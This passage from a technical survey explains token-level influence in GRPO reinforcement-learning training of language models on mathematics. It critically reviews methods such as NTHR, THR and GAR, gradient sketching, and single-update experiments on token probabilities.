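| NTHR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22 | 250 | 522 | 4.2% |
| NTHR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 25 | 262 | 551 | 4.5% |
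| NTHR | DeepSeek-1.5B, DeepScaler | 44 | 700 | 1,176 | 3.7% |
| THR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 37 | 347 | 834 | 4.4% |
| THR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 39 | 422 | 1,206 | 3.2% |
| THR | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 26 | 625 | 968 | 2.7% |

The shares are small partly because generation is slow, since these runs discard every prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and generate more until the batch is full. But scoring also takes little time in absolute terms. In the first row, the pass that records the old probabilities takes 55 seconds, two and a half times as long as the scoring. In Deng and colleagues' measurements for THR, moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added only 2 seconds to the scoring time, because scoring does not operate on the model's inner layers.

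### Setting the threshold

Many tokens have an NTHR only slightly above zero. To decide which scores are large enough to act on, Deng and colleagues use the correct responses as a yardstick. They score the tokens of each correct response against *M* in the same way and average the scores within that response:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{|y_i^+|}\sum_{k\in y_i^+} r_k^\top M\, h_k, \qquad \tau = \beta\,\min_i \bar{s}_i$$

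The threshold τ is the smallest of these averages times a constant β, which is 1 in most of their runs. With β = 1, a token in an incorrect response exceeds τ if it is more strongly coupled to the correct responses than the average token in the least typical correct response is.

Suppose the two correct responses have averages of 3 and 2. The threshold is then 2, so the algorithm selects a token with a score of 5 but not one with a score of 1. It multiplies the advantage of each selected token by η = 2 × |0.5 − *p*|, where *p* is the fraction of correct responses. With 2 correct out of 8, η is 0.5, so the selected token's advantage goes from −0.58 to −0.29. With 4 correct out of 8, η is zero, so selected tokens receive no penalty.

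Deng and colleagues describe the threshold as based on each correct response's influence on the other correct responses, but their formula also counts its influence on itself. A token's coupling with itself is never negative, and neither is a response's total coupling with itself, so including self-influence raises the averages and exempts fewer tokens from the full penalty. It also makes the threshold usable when a group has only one correct response.

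### Rewards for similarity to an expert solution

The output layer can also be used to compare whole responses. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it to distinguish between correct responses, which all get the same reward in ordinary GRPO. Its method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), gives a bonus to correct responses whose gradients resemble the gradient of an expert's written solution. Many mathematics datasets already include such solutions.

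For each token of a correct response, GAR computes how the loss would change with the hidden state, which requires a backward pass through the output layer only. It multiplies this gradient by the hidden state, entry by entry, and averages the result over the tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the outcome is a vector of 4,096 numbers, whereas the gradient of the output layer's weights has 623 million. GAR does the same for the expert solution, once per prompt, and takes the cosine *b* between the two vectors. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, a correct response then gets

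$$\text{reward} = 1 + 0.5\,\max(0,\; b - \bar b)$$

where $\bar b$ is the mean cosine of the correct responses in the group. Incorrect responses get no bonus, and GAR computes no gradients for them.

On Qwen3-8B with 16 responses per prompt, GAR added 8.3% to training step time. Zheng and colleagues measured 37.1% for G2RL, which compares gradients from several layers, and 43.7% for Grad2Reward, which runs a backward pass through a judge model. One pass back through the output layer takes about a tenth as much compute as a forward pass through the whole model, because the output layer holds only 623 million of the model's 8 billion weights. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the two take about the same amount, which is roughly ten times too high for the output layer. More of the overhead probably comes from GAR's separate forward pass to collect hidden states, which NTHR avoids.

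Accuracy was somewhat higher with GAR than with GRPO. Over ten training runs, Qwen3-8B solved an average of 9.17% of AIME 2026 problems at the first attempt with GAR and 8.00% with GRPO. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, another competition, the averages were 6.00% with GAR and 4.50% with GRPO.

The cosine in GAR does not measure coupling. Suppose two one-token responses have hidden states (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the gradient with respect to each hidden state points in the same direction as that state. The hidden states are perpendicular, so the output-layer coupling is zero. But the entry-by-entry products of each hidden state and its gradient both point along (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Zheng and colleagues' theorem that the cosine and the coupling agree up to constant factors therefore can't hold in general.

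The better evidence for the cosine is empirical. On six problems with several known solution methods, correct responses had a mean cosine of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another.

This preference can penalize correct responses. Zheng and colleagues prove that GAR never lowers the reward of a correct response below 1, apart from the formatting penalty, but GRPO trains on advantages. If all three responses in a group are correct and have cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, which GRPO normalises to advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. GAR therefore penalizes two correct responses, whereas ordinary GRPO would give all three an advantage of zero.

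### Compressing the whole gradient

Both NTHR and GAR leave out how a step changes the network below the output layer. One can include those effects without storing billions of numbers per gradient by compressing each gradient in a way that roughly preserves inner products.

Random projection compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries. The error in the cosine between two compressed gradients is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of rows. With 128 rows the error is 0.09, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* describes this as comparable to the target signal. With 65,536 rows the error falls to 0.004, but a dense matrix of that size would need about 100 trillion multiplications for each gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

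CountSketch gets similar precision with one addition per parameter. It hashes each parameter's index to one of 65,536 buckets and to a sign, then adds the parameter's gradient entry, multiplied by that sign, to the bucket. All gradients use the same buckets and signs. In the inner product of two sketches, a given parameter's two entries are therefore multiplied by the same sign, which cancels and leaves their product unchanged. Products of entries for different parameters that share a bucket have random signs, so they cancel on average.

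For example, the gradients (3, 1, −2, 4) and (1, 2, 0, 1) have an inner product of 9. If the first and third entries go in one bucket and the second and fourth in another, the sketches give an estimate of 20, 16, 2 or −2, depending on the signs. These four values average 9, but any single estimate is poor because there are only two buckets.

The study that used this method on Qwen2.5-1.5B had earlier saved space by keeping only the first 65,536 parameters. These covered only about 43 rows of the input embedding, the table that assigns a vector to each token, and left out the tokens whose influence the study was meant to trace. CountSketch uses every parameter, so it can't leave out a whole region of the network this way.

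Sketching reduces storage and makes gradients faster to compare, but each gradient still requires a backward pass. This is practical for whole responses or a few chosen tokens, but not for all 4,000 tokens of a group in every training step. The sketch's error also matters more for single tokens, because their combined effect can match the self term even if each contributes only about 1/4,000 of it. For gradients of equal norm, a contribution that small corresponds to a cosine of 0.00025, far below the sketch's error of 0.004.

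### Exact inner products without stored gradients

The factorisation behind NTHR holds in every linear layer. If *a* is the input to a layer at one position and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, the position's contribution to the weight gradient is the outer product of *g* and *a*. The inner product of two responses' gradients in that layer is then

$$\langle G_i, G_j\rangle = \sum_{t}\sum_{s}\,\langle a_t^{(i)}, a_s^{(j)}\rangle\,\langle g_t^{(i)}, g_s^{(j)}\rangle$$

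where *t* and *s* run over the positions of the two responses. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this the "ghost dot-product" and uses it to compare all pairs of examples in a batch after a single backward pass. Stored gradients would need memory for the batch size times the number of parameters, as *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out.

The ghost method adds no approximation, but the memory and computation it needs grow with the square of the response length. For a layer with 1,536 inputs and outputs, it saves memory only up to about 1,090 tokens. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that estimates the arithmetic for each layer to choose between the ghost method and building the gradient. By the paper's formulas, comparing 2 correct with 6 incorrect responses in such a layer takes about 9 billion operations with either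 method when responses are 500 tokens long. At 3,400 tokens, the ghost method takes over six times as many operations as building the gradients.

Each type of layer also needs its own formula. For the input embedding, the inner product is zero unless the two positions hold the same token, according to *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025).

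Liu and colleagues note that keeping the positions separate allows scores for single tokens, but that these don't mean the same thing as NTHR scores. In the inner layers, attention lets later tokens use what was computed at earlier positions, so after one backward pass over a response, the vector *g* at a position mixes the effect of training on that position's token with the effects of training on later ones. Isolating one token's coupling takes a separate backward pass for that token. The output layer doesn't have this problem because it comes after all the attention layers.

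For whole examples, the ghost method fits easily into training. *Traceprop* (2026) records per-example gradients during training's normal backward pass, which avoids another pass through the data afterwards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Post-Training*, compare each example with a small set of target data and adjust the update accordingly, within the same forward and backward pass. They tested this on supervised training and on reinforcement learning with human-preference and correctness rewards.

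Liu and colleagues' library can also account for Adam. It computes the step Adam would take if one example supplied the whole gradient, but these per-example steps don't add up to the full-batch step.

The symmetry of coupling gives another way to compute exact scores for single tokens. The score of token *m* against all the correct responses is the rate at which its log-probability changes when the parameters move along the correct responses' summed gradient. One could therefore compute that gradient with ordinary backward passes, take a tiny step along it, and run the model over the incorrect responses again. Dividing the changes in log-probability by the step size would give the scores of all 3,000 tokens at once, with the inner layers included. The procedure needs a separate step for every prompt and enough memory for one full gradient. Each step must be small enough for the first-order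 formula to hold but large enough for the changes to exceed rounding errors. The procedure would also take several times as long as NTHR. In Deng and colleagues' first timed run, a single forward pass over the batch took 55 seconds, compared with 22 for NTHR.

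## Experiments with a single update

The first-order formula predicts how one small training step changes the log-probability of every token. To test it, researchers record the log-probability a model assigns to each token in a fixed batch of responses. They then take one training step and record the log-probabilities of the same tokens again. Because the text stays the same, any difference comes from the change in the model's parameters.

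With a single update, researchers can isolate the effect of one change by going back to the saved model, changing only that one thing and repeating the step on the same batch. Full training runs don't allow this. Two runs that treat incorrect responses differently start to sample different text after the first step, and from then on they differ in their data as well as in the algorithm.

The changes are small enough that the choice of software can affect the measurements. Cheng and colleagues point out that the program that generates responses and the program that trains the model give slightly different log-probabilities even when the parameters are identical, so they used the training program to measure log-probabilities both before and after the update.

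### Correct responses after one GRPO step

Deng and colleagues tested three small models: Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from the MATH dataset, and DeepSeek-1.5B on AIME problems. Each model wrote 8 responses to a question, and they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each question, they took one GRPO step on that question alone, averaged the change in log-probability over its correct responses, and reset the model. They then repeated the procedure with positive-only training, which sets every negative advantage to zero. Ren, who describes the experiment with 40 MATH questions in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, adds that the learning rate was larger than usual to make the changes easier to see.

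GRPO made the correct responses less probable on a significant portion of the questions with DeepSeek-1.5B, and changed their probability only slightly on many questions with the two Qwen models. Positive-only training raised their probability much more on most questions, often several times as much where GRPO's gains were smallest.

Some advantage for positive-only training is built into the comparison. Let $\bar g^+$ be the average gradient of the correct responses' log-probabilities and $\bar g^-$ the same average for the incorrect ones. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the group, so a plain gradient step moves the parameters in proportion to $\bar g^+ - \bar g^-$. To first order, the average log-probability of the correct responses then changes by

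$$\Delta \;\propto\; \lVert \bar g^+\rVert^2 - \langle \bar g^+, \bar g^-\rangle$$

Positive-only training gives the first term alone, which is never negative. The two conditions therefore differ by the second term, which is the effect of the penalties.

If the incorrect responses are nearly identical to the correct ones, the two terms almost cancel and the probability of the correct responses barely changes. $\Delta$ is negative only if the second term exceeds the first, which requires $\bar g^-$ to be longer than $\bar g^+$. Incorrect responses tend to have longer gradients when they contain more tokens or when the model assigned those tokens lower probability.

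*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes an example of each kind outside mathematics, in a model trained to answer questions using a search engine. The examples come from the two most severely affected questions examined in the paper. For one question, the correct and incorrect responses differ only in their final answers, which are "North Queensland Cowboys" and "North Queensland" respectively. For the other, the correct response contains a single search and the answer "Sam-I-Am", while the incorrect response is longer and less probable.

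Deng and colleagues found nearly correct responses to some of the questions with the smallest gains in their own experiment. One, from Qwen2.5-0.5B, was the response described earlier that had the right answer in the wrong format. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the most affected question is about how many times a parabola meets each of two mirror images of itself. The incorrect response includes both intersections with one image but omits the single intersection with the other, so its answer is 20 instead of 21. For DeepSeek-1.5B, the most affected question is about the number of combinations on a redesigned lock. The response reaches the right answer, 770, several times but continues with more checks until it reaches the length limit.

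These examples fit the theory, but they don't show that nearly correct responses are more common on affected questions than on others, because the paper doesn't report a count of such responses for both kinds of question.

### When incorrect responses help

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, penalties helped on some questions, where the correct responses gained more from GRPO than from positive-only training. For these questions, $\langle \bar g^+, \bar g^-\rangle$ in the expression above was negative.

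Deng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Penalties may squeeze probability towards correct responses the model is already confident in. Alternatively, some penalized tokens may have negative coupling with the correct responses, as happens when two responses choose different tokens after the same prefix. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the total change for each question.

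The number of questions that count as cases of lazy likelihood displacement is also unclear, because the definition allows any small constant ε as the threshold for too small a gain, and the published results don't fix a value. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* suggests comparing the gain on a question with the average gain on the others. Some questions would almost always qualify by that standard, because gains are rarely equal. The falls in probability with DeepSeek-1.5B are clearer evidence because they don't depend on the choice of threshold.

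A larger gain in probability may not make a model better. Ren warns that a model can become more confident in certain correct responses without reasoning better. When Deng and colleagues ran positive-only training for longer, it gave slightly lower benchmark scores than GRPO.

### Predicting which questions are affected

The theorem on lazy likelihood displacement gives a score, II − I, that should be high for questions whose correct responses gain little probability. Deng and colleagues tested this on 57 AIME questions with DeepSeek-1.5B and 47 MATH questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They ranked the questions once by score, highest first, and once by the measured change in the log-probability of correct responses, lowest first. They then counted how many questions appeared near the top of both lists.

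| Model | Questions compared | Overlap using the score | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | Top 10 of 57 | 50% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | Top 15 of 57 | 75% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Top 10 of 47 | 60% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Top 15 of 47 | 75% | 31.9% |

The score is clearly related to the outcome. If the two top-10 lists were unrelated, they would share at least 5 entries about 1% of the time with 57 questions, and at least 6 about 0.3% of the time with 47 questions. The top-15 figures must be approximate, since 75% of 15 is not a whole number.

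A random ranking is a weak baseline, however. The score is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the length of the responses, and it also depends on the fraction that are correct. Either of these alone might predict the affected questions fairly well, without hidden states or prediction errors, but the researchers didn't test them. The overlap also depends only on the order of the questions, so it doesn't show whether the score predicts the size of a change, or whether a high score means a fall or just a small gain.

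It is also not certain which score the researchers ranked. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives the same percentages but describes the score as the average influence of tokens in incorrect responses. That description leaves out term I, the effect of the correct responses on one another.

### Sparing individual tokens

The ranking test concerns whole questions. To test the scores of individual tokens, Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update experiment without penalizing any token whose NTHR exceeded the threshold τ. As a control, they removed the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens in the incorrect responses.

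Sparing the high-NTHR tokens from the penalty improved the change in the correct responses' log-probability on every question shown, for all three models. Sparing random tokens helped only modestly. Selecting tokens by NTHR also did better than GRPO on the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B questions where positive-only training had done worse. This would make sense if some penalties help the correct responses, since positive-only training removes every penalty and selection by NTHR keeps the helpful ones.

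This is stronger evidence than the ranking, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. The experiment also tests the output-layer approximation, because they chose the tokens with a score that considers only the output layer but measured the result of a full GRPO update. If the output layer's couplings were unrelated to those of the whole network, the chosen tokens should have done no better than random ones.

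The control probably exaggerates the method's advantage because it matches the number of spared tokens but not the size of their gradients. Many tokens in a response are nearly certain, and sparing a token with a probability of 0.99 changes very little because its prediction error is almost zero. A token can have a high NTHR only if its prediction error is sizeable. A stricter control that spared random tokens with equally large gradients would show how much of the gain comes from choosing tokens coupled to the correct responses and how much comes from removing more of the penalty.

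### Tokens that move against their advantage

Deng and colleagues added up the changes over whole responses, where large increases for some tokens can cancel out large decreases for others. Cheng and colleagues looked at each token separately. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with batches of 128 mathematics problems and 8 responses per problem. Their updates include the effects of responses to other prompts, unlike those in the experiments that reset the model for each question.

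Cheng and colleagues call a token boosted if its log-probability rises by more than 0.000001, suppressed if it falls by more than that, and stable otherwise. For nearly half of the tokens, the log-probability changed in the opposite direction to the sign of the token's advantage, which they call token flipping. The proportions of boosted, suppressed and stable tokens were very similar in correct and incorrect responses, as were the sizes of the changes, although one might intuitively expect GRPO to boost most tokens in correct responses and suppress most tokens in incorrect ones. The pattern persisted throughout training and appeared in all three models.

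So the advantage is a poor predictor of whether a particular token's probability will rise or fall. GRPO can still make progress, because a small plain gradient step always raises the advantage-weighted sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, unless the gradient is zero. Weighted this way, the changes in the intended direction add up to more than the changes in the opposite direction, even if they are barely more common.

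To find out where the flipping comes from, Cheng and colleagues updated the same saved model once with positive-only training and, separately, once with ordinary GRPO on the same batch. Both times they measured the changes on all the responses, including the incorrect ones that positive-only training had ignored. Flipping was much less common after positive-only training than after GRPO. The cross term predicts this, since identical tokens in correct and incorrect responses no longer produce opposing updates.

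The threshold of 0.000001 is low enough for rounding errors to misclassify some tokens. But rounding errors are unlikely to explain most of the flipping, because positive-only training uses the same arithmetic.

An earlier study, *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), found similar errors of direction when it recorded how many tokens with a positive advantage became more probable during a single training step. It attributes these errors to low-probability tokens, whose large gradients can dominate the update. When these tokens were given less weight, far fewer high-probability tokens with a positive advantage became less probable. This agrees with the coupling formula, in which low-probability tokens have the largest prediction errors and so the greatest effect on other tokens.

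### Removing tokens from the update

Positive-only training removes thousands of tokens at once, so it can't show which ones matter. To test specific tokens, Cheng and colleagues chose a candidate token and a set of other tokens that might affect it. They made one update with the full batch and another with the chosen set left out, or masked, and compared the candidate's log-probability after each update. If it was higher after the full update, the chosen tokens had raised it.

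They repeated this for many candidates and recorded the boost rate, the share of candidates that the masked tokens had boosted. They also ran the test updating only the output layer.

| Masked tokens | Boost rate, output layer only | Boost rate, all parameters | Mean change in log-probability, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6% | 50.2% | +0.005 |
| Same token as the candidate, low confidence | 74.1% | 75.0% | +0.031 |

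Random tokens boosted about as many candidates as they suppressed. Identical tokens that the model had been unsure of boosted about three quarters of the candidates and raised their probability by around 3% on average. Tokens with stronger predicted coupling boosted a larger share of candidates, and masking more of the most strongly coupled tokens increased both that share and the average change in probability.

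Sets that met only one of the two conditions had boost rates of about 66% and 44%. The formula helps explain why one rate is above 50% and the other below. The similarity of the prediction errors is never negative for identical tokens, even when the model is fairly confident, but it is often slightly negative for different tokens because they compete for some of the same probability.

The test confirms that a token can change the probability of the same token elsewhere in the batch. But the formula seems to predict a boost rate much higher than 75%. If only the output layer changes, rewarding one of two identical tokens should nearly always boost the other. The boost rate was only 74% even in that condition, so effects in the rest of the network can't account for the shortfall.

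Mixed rewards might explain why the update did not always boost the candidate. Identical tokens raise the candidate's probability if they come from correct responses and lower it if they come from incorrect ones. The description of the test omits which responses supplied the masked tokens. A boost rate above 50% suggests that rewards outweighed penalties in the masked sets, but some sets may have contained mostly penalized tokens. The learning rate of 0.1 may also have been large enough to make the first-order formula inaccurate.

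For the same reason, the masking test is stronger evidence of transfer between responses for rewards than for penalties. The formula treats rewards and penalties alike except for the sign, but the direct evidence on penalties comes mainly from Deng and colleagues' experiment with spared tokens.

### How well the output layer predicts the full update

Cheng and colleagues checked the output-layer approximation behind NTHR and THR by comparing full and output-layer updates on the same batch. The two updates agreed in direction on about 70% of tokens, and this share was stable throughout training.

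The 70% agreement suggests a looser match between the approximation and the full update than they conclude. About as many tokens rise as fall, so two unrelated updates would agree on about half of them, and 70% is only two fifths of the way from there to perfect agreement. If the two sets of changes followed a joint normal distribution, 70% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.59, and the output-layer changes would account for only about a third of the variance in the full changes.

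The measure counts a tiny change as much as a large one, and the direction of a tiny change is easy to get wrong. Agreement could be considerably higher among the tokens with the largest changes, which matter most, but Cheng and colleagues report only the overall figure.

In the masking test, identical, low-confidence tokens had a similar effect on average under both kinds of update, with boost rates of 74.1% and 75.0%. But the two updates could boost different candidates and still produce similar rates.

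The output-layer approximation therefore seems reasonable for comparing groups of tokens or whole questions, where some of the errors can average out, but it is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a single token. This matters for NTHR and THR because they select which weights to change token by token. Deng and colleagues' experiment shows that the tokens above the threshold do more harm as a group than random ones, but many of the individual selections may still be wrong.

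### The problem with Adam

Cheng and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the masking test because Adam's first step preserves little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, both averages contain only the current gradient *g*. After Adam's standard correction for starting from zero, the update to a parameter is

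$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The effect of one token is hard to measure when the update ignores the size of the gradient. Suppose that a parameter has a gradient of 5, of which the masked token contributed 2. Without the token, the gradient is 3, which has the same sign, so the parameter moves exactly as before. Another parameter has a gradient of 0.1, to which the token contributed 0.3. Without the token, the gradient is −0.2, so the parameter moves the opposite way, even though the token contributed less here than to the first parameter. With plain gradient descent, removing a token changes the step in proportion to what the token contributed.

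The choice of optimiser also affects comparisons between GRPO and positive-only training. Adam's first step changes each parameter by nearly the same amount, so only the signs of the changes can vary. Positive-only training gives the signs that, to first order, most increase the average log-probability of the correct responses, so GRPO could at best equal it. If Deng and colleagues used Adam with newly initialised moving averages, the first-order theory could not explain why GRPO did better on some questions, but the enlarged learning rate could.

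Plain gradient descent is less artificial here than in most language-model training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning and found that gradient descent performed about as well as AdamW, a common version of Adam. It needs a much higher learning rate, which is why Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 for the masking test and 0.000001 for ordinary training.

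The two optimisers can perform similarly and still have different side effects. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, AdamW noticeably changed about 9% of the parameters, and plain gradient descent changed about 0.01%. Adam enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually small, so a coupling that depends on many such parameters could matter under Adam and have almost no effect under plain gradient descent.

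A different problem in later steps is that part of each update comes from earlier batches, because Adam moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the cosine between this average and the next gradient. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where the old average was almost perpendicular to the new gradient. With Adam's usual settings, if successive gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the current batch would supply only 19% of the squared length of the updated average.

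Momentum from earlier batches might therefore cause some of the token flipping. It changes the probabilities of tokens in the current batch regardless of their advantages, so it could push similar proportions of tokens up and down in correct and incorrect responses. The first-order formula doesn't include this effect, since its cross term covers only tokens in the same batch. The comparison with positive-only training would rule out momentum if the optimizer's running averages were empty at the start of both updates, but Cheng and colleagues mention restoring only the model's parameters in their published procedure.

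Adam's later steps are in one respect easier to analyse than its first, because the average of squared gradients changes slowly by then, so one can treat the scaling of each parameter as nearly fixed during a single step. The effects of the tokens in the current batch then add up, as in plain gradient descent, but with a different weight on each parameter. A masking test could measure these effects if it started with Adam's averages from a training run already under way.

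*One Step, One Lead* (2026) uses a similar design to study a different question. It updates Qwen3-4B twice in a row on mathematics and chat prompts, carrying the optimiser's state from the first update to the second. It compares signals that might identify the tokens that the second update moves in the opposite direction from the first. Cheng and colleagues' masking test could be repeated with this approach to find out whether identical, low-confidence tokens still have the strongest influence under Adam.

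## Measurements of which tokens carry the most influence

Cheng and colleagues chose groups of tokens in advance for the masking test. Deng and colleagues instead used THR to score every token in a response for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which shows how unevenly influence is spread. Most tokens scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher or lower. Correct and incorrect responses both contained tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative scores.

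The mixture of signs follows from the coupling formula. Suppose two correct solutions reach nearly the same prefix, and one continues with "count" and the other with "list". Rewarding "count" lowers the probability of "list", which can give "count" a negative THR even though it is in a correct response. If an incorrect response continues with a third word, penalizing that word usually raises the probability of the other two, so it gets a positive THR. Scores in correct responses also include each token's effect on itself, which is never negative, so some positive scores there mean only that the token was rewarded.

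Using a threshold like the one for NTHR, Deng and colleagues counted 18% of tokens as influential in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14% in a 7-billion-parameter one. They attribute the lower share to the larger model's greater confidence. They also compared the influential tokens in each sample with an equal number of tokens where the model's prediction had the highest entropy. The two sets often overlapped by around 90%, whereas a random choice would give about 14% to 18%.

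Entropy is much simpler to compute than THR because it requires no comparison with other responses. It identifies nearly the same tokens because a confident prediction has almost no error, and without an error there is no coupling. But entropy has no sign, so it can't distinguish a penalty that hurts the correct responses from one that helps them.

### Correct words inside a wrong solution

Deng and colleagues marked the tokens with high NTHR in the flawed solution to the problem about odd primes below 30. These tokens include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which are all correct in context.

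NTHR adds up a token's coupling with every token of the correct responses, and coupling is strongest between identical tokens. Each of the three words occurs at least four times in the correct solution printed beside the flawed one, and each occurrence adds a term to the score. A term is large only if the word was hard to predict in both places. After "the set of all", the model could reasonably continue with "odd", "prime" or "the". The word "numbers" after "odd" is much easier to predict, so it should score close to zero.

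At the mistake itself, the formula predicts the opposite effect. The flawed list of odd numbers ends with a closing brace after 27, while the correct one continues to 29. The prefixes are similar and the next tokens differ, so penalizing the brace should make the correct continuation more probable. GRPO gives the brace and the word "prime" the same advantage.

Deng and colleagues also ranked words by their average THR in responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to competition problems. They sorted the top 50 into five kinds of reasoning step, including transformations ("conversion", "equivalent"), decisions ("instead", "determine") and verification ("confirms"). The ranking is weak evidence that words used in reasoning steps have the most influence. Ranking by average favours rare words, because one high score can put a word that occurs only once near the top. The list also includes "paper" and "present",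 which may come from the wording of particular problems.

### Template words and reasoning words

Cheng and colleagues measured which tokens an update makes more probable under positive-only training and under GRPO. They used a tagger to group the tokens by part of speech, then calculated each group's share of the total increase in log-probability. After positive-only training, most of the increase went to template tokens, such as symbols and determiners. With GRPO, more of it went to nouns, verbs and conjunctions, including words that link the steps of an argument.

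The shares must add up to 100%, so a smaller boost for template tokens raises the share of nouns even if the boost for nouns stays the same. The tagger also labels words by grammar rather than by their role in reasoning, so it would put "step" in a heading into the same group as "intersection".

The explanation that Cheng and colleagues propose, the cancellation hypothesis, is that correct and incorrect responses push in opposite directions on whatever they have in common. Let $m_i$ be how strongly the gradient of response *i* points in some direction, such as the one that makes a particular word more probable. The net push in that direction is

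$$S = \sum_i A_i\, m_i = \sum_i A_i\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average over the group. The two forms are equal because the advantages sum to zero. *S* is therefore proportional to the covariance between a response's advantage and the presence of the word. In a group with 2 correct responses out of 8, with $m_i$ set to 1 for each response that contains the word and 0 for the others, the net push is:

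| Responses that contain the word | Positive-only training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct, all 6 incorrect | +3.46 | 0 |
| Both correct, 3 incorrect | +3.46 | +1.73 |
| Both correct, no incorrect | +3.46 | +3.46 |
| No correct, 3 incorrect | 0 | −1.73 |

Positive-only training reinforces the word equally in the first three cases. GRPO reinforces words that are more common in correct responses, but not words that every response uses. A single reward for the whole response can therefore give different tokens different amounts of credit.

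The credit is noisy, however, because it depends on a correlation in a small sample. If a word has nothing to do with correctness and appears in each response with probability one half, its net push averages zero, but the standard deviation is 1.41, about 40% of the largest value in the table. The noise averages out only over many prompts.

Cancellation is closely related to the benefit of a baseline. For a single prompt, positive-only training and GRPO have nearly the same average update direction, because subtracting a baseline changes only the variation between samples. Much of the template boost in positive-only training is therefore sampling noise. The update makes template words more probable because they appeared in the sampled responses, and the penalties in GRPO remove most of this effect. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about variance. In their idealised case, if the inner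 product of any two responses' gradients is 60% of each gradient's squared length, cancellation reduces the squared length of the update by 60%.

If "prime" occurs equally often in correct and incorrect responses, its rewards and penalties cancel. Deng and colleagues consider this harmful because the correct responses gain less probability, while Cheng and colleagues consider it useful because the word does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They can both be right, since a smaller gain in the probability of particular correct responses need not make the model less accurate. The harm is clear when the penalties outweigh the rewards and a word required in every good solution becomes less probable.

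### What the boosted tokens are worth

A smaller update could just be less effective, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the tokens that GRPO boosts are useful. They sampled equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens. For each token, they had the model write 256 continuations from the prefix with the token added and 256 from the prefix alone, then compared the success rates.

Some continuations from the prefix alone choose the same token, which makes the difference too small. The researchers correct for this by dividing by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. If the model succeeds 60% of the time with the token and 55% of the time from the prefix alone, and *p* is 0.5, the corrected difference is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10. This matches the 10-point gap between the token's 60% success rate and the alternatives' 50%.

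Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones, in both correct and incorrect responses. The gap was small, in the thousandths. With 256 continuations on each side and a success rate near 50%, the difference for one token has a standard error of about 0.044, even before the correction. The result therefore applies to averages over many tokens and doesn't show that GRPO evaluates individual tokens reliably.

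Any policy-gradient method that works should also produce a positive gap, since its purpose is to make choices that lead to reward more probable. How the gap varies is more informative. It grew when the researchers enlarged the batch or sampled more responses per prompt. It shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all the responses in a group were correct or nearly all were incorrect. This shrinkage is expected if opposing signals cancel, because such groups contain few of them.

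Cheng and colleagues then ranked the tokens by entropy and calculated the average gap for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. It was widest for about the top 40%. The average rises only when the added tokens have a wider gap than those already included, so the highest-entropy tokens must have a narrower gap than some of those just below them. When the model is extremely uncertain, it may be choosing between wordings that work equally well. The probabilities of tokens the model is confident about barely change, and the correction makes their values very noisy, multiplying the error by 100 at *p* = 0.99.

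### Low-probability tokens and large gradients

A token's probability is a simpler predictor of its influence. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* proves that the length of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two limits, both proportional to 1 − *p*. A token with a probability of 0.1 should therefore have a gradient roughly 90 times as long as one with a probability of 0.99. The limits are far apart in a deep network because each includes a product of constants from every layer the gradient passes through. The paper's measurements are better evidence for this relationship, since the measured gradient lengths were roughly proportional to 1 − *p*.

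To test influence directly, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles and updated it using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. This update changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update on those tokens alone did. In an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens above 0.75 became more probable. The rest of the batch thus affects the probability of a token the model already favours more than the token's own reward does.

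*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradients of different groups of tokens with the full gradient:

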